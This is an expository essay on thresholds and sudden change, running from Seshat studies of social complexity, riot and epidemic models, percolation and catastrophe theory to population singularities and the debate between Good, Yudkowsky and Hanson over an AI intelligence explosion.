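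A state that formed where people had plenty of room to leave would count against the theory. One reply, *Carneiro's Social Circumscription Theory*, offers Uganda as such a case. Another, *Two Metaphors and a Myth*, notes that Carneiro compared population pressure to heating a pot of water, and objects that the pressure may be undetectable. This second objection seems more serious. In Engels's kettle example, a thermometer can measure the temperature, but if archaeologists can infer population pressure only from the wars it supposedly caused, they have no independent measure of the control quantity.

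Population is also a loose guide to social structure in larger samples. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (Hamilton, Walker and colleagues, 2020) compared more than a thousand societies. Each additional level of political hierarchy went with roughly four times the population, but the ranges overlapped so much that a large society wasn't necessarily a complex one. Spencer was right that larger societies tend to be more complex, but these data don't identify a population at which one kind of society becomes another.

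### Thresholds in the Seshat databank

The Seshat databank describes hundreds of past polities, from villages to empires, using more than 1,500 historical and archaeological variables, so researchers can follow societies through time. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) took 51 of these variables for 285 polities in 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before industrialisation. They combined them into nine measures, covering population, territory, the size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a cloud of data points is most spread out. That direction captured 77% of the variation. They concluded that societies have become complex in largely the same way, with the nine measures rising together.

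A component that accounts for little of the variation in a dataset can still contain a clear pattern. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, illustrate this with a regular wave drawn along a straight line. The line's direction accounts for 98% of the variation, and the wave is in the other 2%. They therefore examined the second component of Turchin's data, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. A polity's score on this component rises when writing, texts and money develop faster than population and territory, and falls when population and territory grow faster.

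As polities rise along the main dimension of complexity, their average second score falls, rises, then falls again. Shin and colleagues infer that polities at first mostly get bigger. At the Scale Threshold, further growth begins to depend on better ways of storing and passing on information. Once a polity has these, it crosses the Information Threshold and can expand again. The Kansai region of Japan was just short of the Information Threshold in about AD 400 and past it by 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, a Chinese-style script and a law code, and the dominant clan had greatly extended its territory.

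The account is plausible, but weaker than the word "threshold" suggests. Shin and colleagues drew their main results by inspecting graphs, and they call the thresholds "elastic and porous frontiers". The main dimension blends nine characteristics, including writing and money themselves, so the thresholds don't translate into a number of people. Nobody could use them to predict when a particular kingdom will need scribes. The Inca are an awkward case because by 1500 they had passed the Information Threshold with a very low second score, although they kept records on knotted cords. Most other New World societies in the sample never reached the Scale Threshold, so the evidence for the pattern comes mainly from the Old World, where neighbours often borrowed writing and coinage from one another.

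In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) sorted 271 Seshat societies and found two broad types. Two clumps with few cases between them would be expected if societies moved quickly from one stable state to another. Shin and colleagues, whose paper came out a day later, also found two clumps but concluded that the lower one probably comes from the way the records begin. Each region enters the databank at whatever level of complexity its earliest usable evidence shows. If many regions enter at a low level, low scores pile up even if every society then grows without a break.

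Societies that get smaller or simpler might provide a better test. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* finds that such changes are less common than growth but far from rare. Shin and colleagues suggest that a polity may collapse if it outgrows its ability to handle information, but they say the Seshat database is still too small to test this.

### The megasociety threshold

In 2019, another study based on Seshat gave a numerical value for its threshold. The study concerned *moralizing gods*, who watch people and punish wrongdoing. Villagers soon learn who steals, but a thief in a city can go unrecognized among strangers. As *Religion and Morality* explains, the psychologist Ara Norenzayan and colleagues proposed that belief in such gods helped to deter wrongdoing among strangers and allowed large societies to grow. If so, the belief should appear before most of the growth,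 or at least along with it.

Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues reported the opposite in *Nature*. According to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*, their data covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. They claimed that moralizing gods appeared only after a society passed a "megasociety threshold" of about one million people. In the 12 regions where they could make the comparison, complexity rose faster in the seven centuries before the gods first appeared than in the seven centuries after.

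*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the code behind the claim. Of the 801 observations, 490 (61%) contained no information about whether people believed in moralizing gods. The code converted all of these to "absent", which the paper making the claim didn't mention. Eleven of the 12 regions had no known values in the thousand years before the first appearance of moralizing gods. Only the middle Yellow River valley in China had a documented absence.

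These gaps were not random, because the study's definition of moralizing gods required written evidence and small societies without writing were therefore usually marked as unknown. Polynesian ethnography suggests that Hawaiians believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing well before Europeans reached them, but the dataset first records moralizing gods in Hawai'i when Europeans arrived and wrote the beliefs down. A population threshold based on these data may largely reflect the size at which societies begin to leave written records.

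When Beheim and colleagues used three standard ways of handling missing values, including leaving them out, the gods became likely at a complexity score near zero. The megasociety threshold had been 0.6 on the same 0-to-1 scale. They also moved the gods' first appearances back by one century, the smallest unit in the data, and found that the faster growth then came after the gods.

Conquest partly explains why such a small shift could reverse the result. When an empire took over a region, the dataset gave that region the population of the whole empire. The recorded populations of the Deccan in India, Sogdiana in Central Asia and the Kachi Plain in Pakistan jumped from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century, just before the gods' recorded arrival. When the six regions where the gods came with conquerors or missionaries were excluded, complexity rose at about the same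 rate before and after the gods' arrival. In the remaining six, a shift of one century made no clear difference, but a shift of three centuries again placed the gods before the rise in complexity.

The reanalysis removes the support for a threshold at a million people, but it doesn't show that moralizing gods came first. Nearly all the values the original study treated as "absent" were unknown. A model that discards them has data on very few societies without moralizing gods, so it will tend to estimate that such gods were likely almost everywhere. The critics included Norenzayan, and several of them disclosed that they worked on another database of religious history. They weren't neutral, but that doesn't change the number of missing values.

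The 2019 team retracted its paper in 2021 and later published a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, which uses an expanded database and concludes that the main findings do not significantly change. That may be right, but the new result is convincing only to the extent that the old unknowns are now documented absences, because more data with the same kind of gap would have the same bias. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief and cooperation in 15 cultures, still lists systematically missing data among the weaknesses of research that relies on coded ethnographic sources.

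Sparse records can create a false threshold when a higher value of the control quantity also makes evidence more likely to survive. The evidence begins at a certain size, so the effect appears to begin there too. Economic growth may also look sudden if a country starts keeping good statistics only after growth has begun. One safeguard is to rerun the analysis with every gap filled in the way least favourable to the claim. If the threshold moves a long way or vanishes, it can't be located from these records. Another safeguard is to check when the effect could first have left a trace, which for the gods usually meant the arrival of writing. Repeating the analysis on the same data is a much weaker check, but it is hard to avoid in this field. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches to history, counts eight quantitative works on the evolution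 of social complexity, six of which use Seshat.

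## Mathematical models of sudden change

Carneiro and the Seshat researchers searched for thresholds in the records of past societies. Modellers instead write down a rule for how people or things affect one another and calculate what happens as one quantity slowly changes. The calculation can prove that a mechanism can produce a threshold, but not that a real crowd or ecosystem works that way, and some modellers were slow to check whether it did.

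### A riot that one person can stop

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter models how individual decisions to join a riot add up. He gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so cautious people wait until more others have joined. Granovetter takes these thresholds as given and works out what the whole crowd will do.

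Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join in.

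If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the window still breaks, but the riot stops at one person because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

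His general rule is r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t and F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. At each step, the people rioting are those whose thresholds were reached by the previous step. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

To see how a gradual change could produce a jump, Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and increased the standard deviation while keeping the average fixed. Under his rule, about one person riots when the standard deviation is 10, and about four riot when it is 12. At roughly 12.2, the final number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100.

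Granovetter saw no obvious sociological reason for this jump, but the reason may be how many people each extra rioter brings in. At a standard deviation of 12, one extra rioter would directly bring in about 0.7 more people on average. At the critical value, the average is one, so the chain no longer dies out before it reaches the many people with thresholds around 25. If the spread slowly widened over a series of such crowds, riots would grow from one person to two, four and six, and then to nearly everybody, even though a poll of average attitudes would show no change.

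Chance strongly affects the outcome in this model. If crowds of 100 gather at random in a city where personal thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, about 37% of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and about another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half the crowds will produce at most one rioter, and a large riot in one town but not in another needn't reflect any difference between the towns. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to these chance differences between crowds, presumably because someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally joins after seeing one rioter, so the riot can grow even if nobody has a threshold of 1.

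The model is testable if researchers can estimate people's thresholds before the crowd gathers. If they infer the thresholds from the riot, they can always find a set that fits it.

### Reproduction above one

In an epidemic, the control quantity is the reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Each round of infection has R times as many new cases as the round before, so 1,000 initial cases lead to 1,000 × Rⁿ new cases in round n.

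| Round | New cases, R = 0.9 | New cases, R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 590 | 1,611 |
| 10 | 349 | 2,594 |
| 15 | 206 | 4,177 |
| 20 | 122 | 6,727 |

After twenty rounds of infection, one epidemic has produced about 8,900 cases and the other 64,000, including the first 1,000 in each. As with the microphone and loudspeaker, the smaller total levels off at ten times the starting number, while the larger one grows until something limits it, usually immunity among the people patients meet.

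The growth rate of new cases changes smoothly as R passes 1. New cases fall by 1% a round when R is 0.99 and rise by 1% a round when it is 1.01. Crossing the threshold by a small margin also produces a fairly small epidemic. In the simplest model of an epidemic with lasting immunity, an R of 1.01 eventually infects about 2% of the population, and an R of 1.1 infects about 18%.

R also doesn't measure how long a round takes. If a disease takes five days to pass from one person to the next, twenty rounds take 100 days. In a nuclear bomb, where each split atom releases neutrons that split others, a round lasts about ten billionths of a second, and twenty rounds take less than a millionth of a second. The feedback condition for AI research has a similar form and also has to be paired with a separate estimate of speed.

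Health officials can get some warning by tracing small outbreaks. If travellers keep bringing in a disease whose R is below 1, each imported case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself. This average is two cases at R = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99, so outbreaks tend to get larger as R approaches the threshold of 1. But one outbreak that dies out is poor evidence that R is below 1. If the number of people each patient infects varies purely by chance (a Poisson distribution), about 82% of the chains that start from a single case die out even when R is 1.1.

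### Percolation

Percolation is the sudden appearance of long-range connection in a network. For example, a company could build bridges between randomly chosen pairs of islands in a group of a million. The control quantity, c, is the average number of bridges connected to each island. Each bridge has two ends, so half a million bridges make c equal to 1.

Suppose a large number of islands are connected at random, with an average of c connections per island. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed around 1960 that a giant cluster of connected islands first appears at c = 1. The largest cluster contains well under 1% of the islands at c = 0.9, about 18% at 1.1, about 58% at 1.5, and about 80% at 2.

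This is the epidemic threshold in another form. Suppose a walker starts on one island and tries to visit every island that can be reached by bridge. Each new island has, on average, about c other bridges leading from it. The walker soon runs out of new islands if c is below 1, but may reach a large part of the network if c is above 1.

An island is outside the giant cluster only if none of its bridges leads into it. If the cluster contains a share S of all the islands, the probability of this is e^(−cS), so S = 1 − e^(−cS). For c up to 1, the only solution is S = 0. Above 1 there is a second solution, which rises steeply from zero as c increases, but without a jump. The same equation gives the 18% of people infected in the epidemic with an R of 1.1.

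Whether an observer sees a warning depends on what they measure. The average number of islands reachable from a randomly chosen one, including itself, grows from two at c = 0.5 to ten at 0.9, which is a clear warning. Someone who only checks whether two particular islands are connected will probably see no warning, because the probability of a route between them is practically zero at 0.9. It then rises to 3% at 1.1, 34% at 1.5 and 64% at 2. Some AI researchers have used percolation to explain abilities that appear suddenly in neural networks.

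If the company removes bridges at random, the giant cluster disappears at the same value of c at which it appeared. That value depends on the layout of the network. On a large square grid, where each point can be linked only to its four neighbours, the threshold is half of the possible links, or an average of two per point.

### The cusp catastrophe

The French mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory to classify sudden changes, and Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at Warwick, made it famous. In the cusp catastrophe, a system that jumps from one state to another doesn't jump back at the same point. Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article in *Scientific American*, explains the mechanism with a cardboard disk and two rubber bands.

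The disk turns on a pin, and both bands are attached near its edge. The other end of one band is fixed to a board, and the experimenter moves the free end of the other. The disk settles where a small turn either way would increase the energy stored in the bands. At first, moving the free end a little turns the disk only slightly. For some positions of the free end, the disk has two possible resting positions, like two valleys with a ridge between them. It stays in the valley where it started even if the other becomes deeper. Eventually its own valley disappears, and the disk swings round to the other position. If the experimenter moves the band back along the same path, the disk swings back at a different point.

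The stored energy of such a system can be written as x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax, where x is its state, such as the angle of the disk. The system rests where the energy curve is level, so x³ − bx − a = 0. The control quantity a pushes the system one way or the other, and b determines whether the curve can have two valleys. The table shows the resting state for b = 3 as a slowly rises from −3 to 3 and then falls again.

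| a | x while a is rising | x while a is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −2 | −2.00 | 1.00, then jumps to −2.00 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1.00, then jumps to 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

When a is between −2 and 2, its value alone doesn't determine which state the system is in. The state also depends on the system's history, which is called *hysteresis*. Granovetter's crowd with the bell curve shows it too. If nearly everyone is rioting and the standard deviation then falls back to 10, nearly everyone keeps rioting under his rule.

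If b is zero or negative, there is only one valley, and x changes smoothly with a. Lowering b, then changing a, and then raising b again therefore avoids the jump. Zeeman's example is water turning from liquid to gas, which Engels used to illustrate a leap. This change can happen without boiling if temperature and pressure follow a path around water's critical point.

### The attack on catastrophe theory

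Zeeman thought the most important applications might be in biology and the social sciences. He modelled a dog that might attack or flee, with rage and fear as the control quantities, and a nation choosing between war and surrender, with threat and cost as the controls. He also claimed that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, a catastrophe must describe the process. This claim was too broad, because Thom's theorem covers only processes that minimise or maximise some function and have no more than four control quantities. The rubber bands clearly minimise energy, but for the nation, Zeeman could suggest only that its government keeps adjusting its policy to win public support.

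The mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked applications of catastrophe theory in 1977. The economist J. Barkley Rosser, who defends the theory, reviews the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003). The critics complained that most of the models were purely qualitative and that those with numbers often used bad ones. One of their main targets was Zeeman's study of riots at Gartree Prison in 1972. Zeeman measured "alienation" by punishments plus segregation, and "tension" by sickness plus welfare visits and applications to the governor. He claimed to see two cusp surfaces in the scattered points. Rosser accepts most of the criticism of this study.

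Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, used a model of war as their main example and argued that such models only restate that discontinuities exist. They also argued that some surface can always be made to fit a set of points, so a good fit in one region can't verify the whole shape. Rosser replies that this objection would rule out almost any curved statistical model. Rosser's reply seems right, but a modeller still has to show that the surface predicts new points, which the prison study didn't do.

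Rosser's defence is stronger for Zeeman's model of stock-market crashes, in which some traders judge what a share is worth and others follow the trend. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because the trend-followers didn't have rational expectations. This objection looked weaker after American shares fell 22% in one day in October 1987, and models with both kinds of trader later became common. But most of those models don't use catastrophe theory, so their success supports Zeeman's account of the traders more than it supports his cusp.

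Critics of catastrophe theory accepted some of its applications in physics and engineering. An engineer can, for example, measure the forces on a bent beam and calculate from physical laws when it will snap the other way. Thom himself wrote in 1983 that the main criticism of the theory's practical value was "in essence well founded", and defended it as a way to understand and classify similar situations. In making this more modest case, he gave up most of the claim that the theory could predict anything.

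One of Zeeman's animal examples contains a proper test. Some tropical fish flee from larger fish when far from their nests, but turn and fight near them. If an intruder comes to the nest, the owner chases it for some distance and then gives up. The cusp implies that the fish will give up a chase farther from the nest than where it stops fleeing. A biologist could measure both distances, and equal distances would count against the cusp. This is a better test than looking for a jump, because many mechanisms produce jumps.

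### Early-warning signals

In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed general warning signals for tipping points. Before a valley disappears it becomes flatter, so the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. If the system in the cusp example moves back at a speed proportional to the slope, a small disturbance takes about five times as long to fade at a = 1.9 as at a = 0, and about seventeen times as long at a = 1.99. The resting state itself gives little warning, since it moves only from −1.73 to −1.18 between a = 0 and a = 1.9.

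If a system recovers slowly, new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded. Its measurements then swing more widely (rising variance), and each one resembles the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation). An ecologist could look for both trends in daily oxygen readings from a lake without knowing the equations that govern the lake.

Researchers often tested early warning signals on historical cases chosen because a sudden change had occurred. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a mistake in a California criminal trial. The prosecution argued that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching a description, and treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match. Similarly, even if most collapses come after a warning signal,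 most warning signals may not be followed by a collapse.

Boettiger and Hastings showed that the choice of cases can itself create the signals. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so no threshold was approaching, but in 266 runs the population collapsed by chance. Those runs were more likely than the simulations as a whole to show rising variance or autocorrelation just before the collapse. Because the population normally returns towards its usual size, it reaches the critical size only through a rapid series of chance declines. Measurements taken during those declines are unusually far from the average and similar to their neighbours, which looks like slow recovery.

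Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapse of these populations doesn't make the signal right, because at the moment of the forecast the populations would still probably have recovered. They also fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to the 266 runs and found no such approach in any of them. They caution that this method may have the same problem, and recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, in which researchers keep the copies that don't collapse.

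False alarms would be a problem even without this bias. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a tipping point, and that the signals appear in 18 of those and in 10% of the other 980. Then 98 of the 116 lakes with signals are not approaching a tipping point. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* finds a similar pattern in real markets, where variability rose before every known crash studied but also rose strongly seven times without a crash.

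Warning signals can also be absent before a real tipping point, as Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found in fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. Recovery slows only for a particular combination of the variables. Ecologists who count only the adults in a population may miss the slowdown if it is mainly in the number of juveniles.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested early warning signals on honeybee colonies. In the models they analysed, a colony shrinks as more foraging bees die, and reaches zero at a critical death rate. The colony should recover from disturbances more slowly as it approaches that rate, but detecting this takes longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. The expected trends appeared in temperature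 records from real hives, but they were little help in predicting which colonies would collapse. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a modest one.

### Which changes give warning

The table separates the four mechanisms from a chance jump, in which a series of random disturbances pushes a system out of a valley that isn't getting flatter.

| Mechanism | Possible warning | When the warning fails |
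|---|---|---|
| Personal thresholds in a crowd | Small riots get larger as the spread of thresholds widens | There is only one crowd to observe, or one person makes the difference |
| Reproduction above one | Small outbreaks get larger as R approaches 1 | Nobody traces them, or R rises past 1 between outbreaks |
| Percolation | The average cluster grows | The observer checks only a few distant connections |
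| Cusp catastrophe | Recovery slows, and variance and autocorrelation rise | The control quantity moves too fast, the records are too short, or the observer measures the wrong variable |
| Chance jump | None | Always |

A sudden shock can also push a system past a threshold without warning, because the warnings depend on a gradual approach. A warning may also not indicate how large the change will be. Recovery slows before some smooth changes too, including the bee colony's decline to zero in the models. In the cusp example, an observer can't tell from the slow recovery at −1.18 that the next resting state is near 2. They need a model of the mechanism to predict that state, and they also need to know how fast the control quantity is moving to predict the date of the change.

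## Growth singularities and the first intelligence explosion arguments, 1960–2014

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They had fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of data and explained the growth with a feedback loop. Five years later the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a similar loop for intelligent machines, and most later arguments about an AI takeoff concern whether his loop would work.

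### The population singularity

Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that the human population's growth rate should rise with its size. People can communicate, so they can cooperate against nature, and a larger population may cooperate more effectively. In most models of animal populations, by contrast, growth slows as numbers rise because the animals compete for food.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes this assumption as dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where y is the population, s is a constant and B measures how strongly size raises the growth rate. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the population reaches infinity at a finite date. The 24 population estimates in the 1960 paper gave a B of almost exactly 1, so doubling the population doubled its growth rate. The fitted population was roughly 179 billion divided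 by the number of years left until late 2026. The paper named an exact day partly as a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The table compares the formula with the real population, in billions.

| Start of year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

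For about thirty years there were more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published a letter in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and the population began to fall below its predictions around 1993.

Between 1975 and 1990, the real population had already grown more slowly than the formula predicted, by about 32% rather than 40%. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), puts the peak of the growth rate in the early 1960s, very soon after the paper appeared. The proposed mechanism required that rate to keep rising, so someone tracking it could have doubted the mechanism well before the population itself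 dropped below the curve.

The loop had three links: more people produce more inventions, inventions produce more food and fewer deaths, and these produce more people. The third link broke when, as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, families had fewer children as more of them survived, especially once people had contraception and lived in cities. There was no sign of this in the good fit, because extra food did mean extra people for nearly all of those two thousand years. The pattern was an empirical law in Mill's sense, and it ended when one of its causes changed.

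The first two links may still hold, and economic output is a better place to look for them than population. But output hasn't kept accelerating either. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay on the history of world output, lists doubling times that shrink from 1,000 years to 15 for the doubling that ended in 1975, but the next doubling took 20. Roodman nevertheless fitted a hyperbola with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC and got a median explosion date of 2047. In the model, the chance of no explosion is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, which makes sense only if the model is certainly right. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, though he doesn't expect infinite output.

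These singularity dates are sensitive to the data. Taagepera (2013) reports in *A world population growth model* that a fit to population up to 1900 had it becoming infinite around 2000, while Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got 2052, give or take ten years. Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. As a share of the time remaining, that error falls only from about a quarter to about a seventh. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove something similar for a model of AI progress with randomly timed improvements. Even if a forecaster knows all the model's parameters, their uncertainty remains a constant fraction of the time left, right up to the explosion.

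Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the doomsday, and von Foerster's paper supports this reading. It predicts an infinite population only if growth continues as before, and then proposes a thermostat-like control on population, which would require cutting the birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, although no such control was introduced. On this reading, the forecast wrongly predicted nothing, but it also predicted little, because the infinity follows arithmetically from assuming that growth continues as before, and that assumption was the claim worth testing.

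### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thought a series of exponentials described the history of world output better than a single hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted such a series to estimates of output since two million BC. In each *growth mode*, output doubles at a steady pace until a faster mode takes over.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
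|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, which hunting outpaced by a factor of about 150. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his December 2000 abstract, Hanson claims only that the pattern ["weakly suggests"](Hanson) such a mode within a century.

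The date of the next transition is harder to estimate. In Hanson's simplest mechanism, a new growth mode cannot start until the economy reaches some threshold of size, density or technology. He estimated the threshold from how much total output had grown during earlier modes, which implied that the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. When he instead used how much each mode's own part of the economy had grown while it dominated, he got 2067 or 2075. With only two past transitions, it is hard to tell which measure is right.

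Hanson tested his models on old data, which few people in this literature have done. Using only figures up to 1900, one model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and actual output grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry about forty years too late.

Later data also count against the preferred model. Its equations imply that output should have doubled in roughly 13 years in the early 2000s, with the doubling time still falling toward 6.3 years, but by Roodman's figures the doubling took from 2000 to 2019. This matters for the forecast of a doubling time in weeks, which starts from the 6.3-year figure. Hanson's other model, which has industry doubling every 15 years, gives a doubling time for the next mode of anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

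In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says the theory predicts that within a century or so the economy will shift to doubling every month or faster, and that the shift will take less than five years. A reader objected that most people would be dead before they could check the prediction.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes the core of his 1965 argument, which has four steps:

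1. People build an *ultraintelligent machine*, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows well enough from the first two. The fourth needs another premise, which Good doesn't state, that design doesn't get harder at each step by more than the improved designer can make up for. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 110. That one designs a machine that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 120.

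The time between steps also matters. If each machine is 10% better than the last and every step takes a year, growth is exponential. If each machine also works 10% faster, and the first step takes a year, infinitely many steps fit into eleven years. Li and colleagues call their random version of this loop a "Good process". An explosion is certain in this process if better AI raises research output by more than ideas get harder to find, and impossible otherwise. In a variant where every improvement takes a fixed time to deploy, ability never reaches infinity, but it still outgrows any exponential.

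Good's argument also starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that this gives a sufficient condition for very fast progress but leaves open how progress would speed up before such a machine exists.

### Humans, chimpanzees and uranium

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, defended Good's loop in 2008. He thought that an AI rewriting itself would either run out of improvements quickly or "go FOOM", and that anything in between would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. That claim seems too strong, because a loop just above its threshold can still grow slowly, as an epidemic with an R of 1.01 does.

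Yudkowsky's other argument doesn't depend on self-improvement. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by the figure he used, and their brains have the same main parts. The two lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans have done anything like going to the moon. So a small change in a brain can make an enormous difference to what an animal achieves, and a small change in an AI might do the same. He wrote that this history "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, and a single case can't support a much stronger claim.

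He compared the threshold to nuclear criticality, where a chain reaction starts to sustain itself although the individual atoms haven't changed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat both comparisons in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the supplement's page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer "Probably" and note that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that human ancestors' brains grew gradually.

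But the supplement also says that nobody knows how far AI is from such a threshold, because nobody knows what changed in humans. It might have been communication, abstract concepts, or several abilities that each had to become good enough. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or AI might need a new architecture and a decade of research. By the supplement's own figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years. That is like repeating the increase from the smaller brain to the larger one five or six times. So size alone is a doubtful control quantity for AI, and the supplement doesn't settle on another.

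The nuclear comparison fails here because nobody can measure how close AI is to a threshold in general intelligence. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added each layer of graphite and uranium. The readings rose as the pile approached criticality, and the team worked out in advance which layer would take it past the threshold. Without a similar measurement for AI, no amount of steady progress counts against the claim that a threshold lies ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for danger doesn't depend on a threshold, so it survives this objection, but the threshold argument becomes a reason for caution rather than a forecast.

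The evolutionary evidence has another explanation. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that evolution selected for fitness and only occasionally favoured intelligence, until social competition briefly made it advantageous. Human intelligence would then have grown quickly because selection pressures changed, without any threshold in how brains work. AI developers have aimed at intelligence all along, so they shouldn't expect the same jump.

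### Hanson's replies

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where both then wrote, Hanson attributed most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Once people could copy one another reliably, useful discoveries accumulated over generations instead of being lost when the discoverer died. Brains clearly matter too, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn to talk. But people 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today and didn't build rockets. If Hanson is right, AI may already have had much of the gain from culture, because language models learn from what people have written. The supplement concedes that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start.

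His second reply was that progress usually comes from many small innovations, so a self-improving AI would need a great many, and one brilliant insight about design wouldn't replace them. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into intelligence could matter far more.

Hanson also expected progress to be shared, because companies copy, buy and sell improvements. A team that got ahead would soon have competitors using similar methods, and the whole economy would speed up together. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems with different designs might be unable to use one another's improvements. This part of the debate is more about who would benefit from fast progress than about how fast it would be, because a feedback loop that runs through a whole industry can still cross the threshold.

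### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad's first argument against the growth assumptions is that sustained hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence. But how extraordinary it is depends on the comparison. Accelerating growth looks bizarre next to the last two centuries of American income, but Roodman finds roughly that pattern in world output over twelve thousand years.

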